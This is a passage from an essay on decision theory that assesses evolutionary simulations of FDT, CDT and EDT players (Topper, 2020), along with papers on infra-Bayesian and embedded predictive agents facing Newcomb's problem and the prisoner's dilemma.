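A defender of CDT can accept the whole model. It shows which type prospers, but a player who has already met her partner still gets 1 or 2 more by defecting. FDT recommends cooperation if the partner's choice, or the process that brought them together, depends on her decision function. The population model doesn't specify whether either does, so it can't show whether the successful players follow FDT.

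### An evolutionary test of functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates populations that include followers of FDT. In the first simulation, players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 1. Of the 10,000 players, a third always cooperate, a third always defect (as followers of CDT would), and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time.

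A follower of FDT chooses as if she were also choosing for every other follower who receives the same signal. With these payoffs, she cooperates if the signal says that her opponent follows FDT and defects otherwise. In the first generation, followers of FDT earn 6.8 on average, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. After 100 rounds of play, the simulation copies 1% of the players, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also reassigns 0.1% to random types.

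Followers of FDT came to dominate the population. Topper reports that they also did well when payoffs were chosen at random and when defectors started as a large majority. If the signal was right only 60% of the time, followers of FDT always defected and had no advantage over followers of CDT. An accuracy of about 65% was enough for followers of FDT to take over eventually.

The simulation doesn't show that followers of FDT succeeded because of the theory. A player with a fixed rule of cooperating with her own type and defecting against everyone else would do equally well. Topper also left out followers of EDT, citing the theory's problems and unpopularity. A follower of EDT could cooperate on similar grounds, since her choice would be evidence about what others of her type will do.

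The signals also protect followers of FDT, since no other type can imitate theirs. Suppose instead that a few players who always defect gave off the same signals in a population made up almost entirely of FDT followers. Their opponents would cooperate 90% of the time, so these imitators would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4, or 9.4. The followers would average only 6.7 among themselves, so the imitators would spread. Followers who knew how common the imitators were would stop cooperating once fewer than 5/9 of the players giving off those signals followed FDT. Cooperation would then disappear, even though FDT would have recommended the best response to the signals at every stage.

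Topper's second simulation uses the problem with two transparent boxes. One always holds 1,000, and the other holds 10,000 if the predictor expects the player to leave the 1,000 behind. When the predictor is right 99% of the time, followers of FDT average 9,910 and followers of CDT average 1,100. FDT quickly takes over, but this follows from how the problem assigns payoffs. Defenders of CDT agree that a disposition to leave the 1,000 behind is profitable in such an environment. If the players instead met the demon from Newcomb's Revenge, who rewards people disposed to take two boxes, the same selection process would favour CDT.

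In the third game, each player guesses a number between 0 and 100 and tries to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. Topper's CDT players leave one another out when they predict the average, so they guess 23.68. FDT players predict everyone's guess, including their own, and guess 21.05, exactly two-thirds of the average. FDT players eventually make up about 78% of the population.

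Topper admits that this version of CDT is "perhaps rather shallow". A follower of CDT can treat their own guess as independent of other people's and still predict those guesses and respond to them, since one guess among 10,000 barely changes the average. If both groups predicted accurately, everyone in them would guess 20 and do equally well. FDT's advantage in this game therefore comes from leaving other people out of CDT's prediction.

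### Agents with richer models

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested another sort of learner on Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesian agents may consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. The agent works out how well each policy would do under the hypothesis least favourable to that policy, then chooses the policy with the best worst case.

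In Aryal and colleagues' version of the problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box may hold 10. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy *a*. Always taking one box earns 10*a*, and always taking both earns 11 − 10*a*, so one-boxing earns more if *a* is above 0.55. The simulated agent takes one box above that accuracy and two below it.

But the agent already has the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as Aryal and colleagues note, it has nothing to learn. Its caution about unknown hypotheses therefore makes no difference either. They say the agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", whereas EDT one-boxes without accurately representing the problem's causal structure. The agent one-boxes because its policy affects the prediction, but updateless CDT and updateless EDT could use the same calculation. The result therefore supports evaluating policies, but doesn't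 favour FDT over those theories. Aryal and colleagues also ran experiments in which the agent does learn, but those involve repeated gambles with no predictor.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to explaining how an agent could learn that another agent's choices are connected with its own. The paper's Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and evidence about either can change what it expects of the other. If it thinks another agent is similar to itself, it treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other agent will cooperate too. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

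The agent doesn't have to read the other agent's code to expect such similarity. In the most general version of the theory, the agent's prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents have a shorter joint description than two unrelated ones, because much of the description applies to both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under this prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, including any other agents there.

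They also prove a convergence theorem that uses Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth condition. If the agents give positive prior probability to the universe they are actually in, their play approaches an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. This equilibrium concept draws on Spohn's dependency equilibria. The general version uses reflective oracles to satisfy the condition with a very broad set of hypotheses, so no computer can run it exactly.

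Meulemans and colleagues argue that such reasoning is rational for agents that are part of the world they predict, and they identify it with EDT. Their agents learn from experience what to expect given each action, but they are designed to choose by those expectations. An agent with the same predictions could use FDT instead if it also knew which correlations came from its decision function.

The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that copies will learn to cooperate. Suppose each copy believes that its own cooperation wouldn't stop the other from defecting. Each then defects and correctly predicts that the other will too. Their belief about cooperation is mistaken, but they see no evidence against it as long as neither cooperates.
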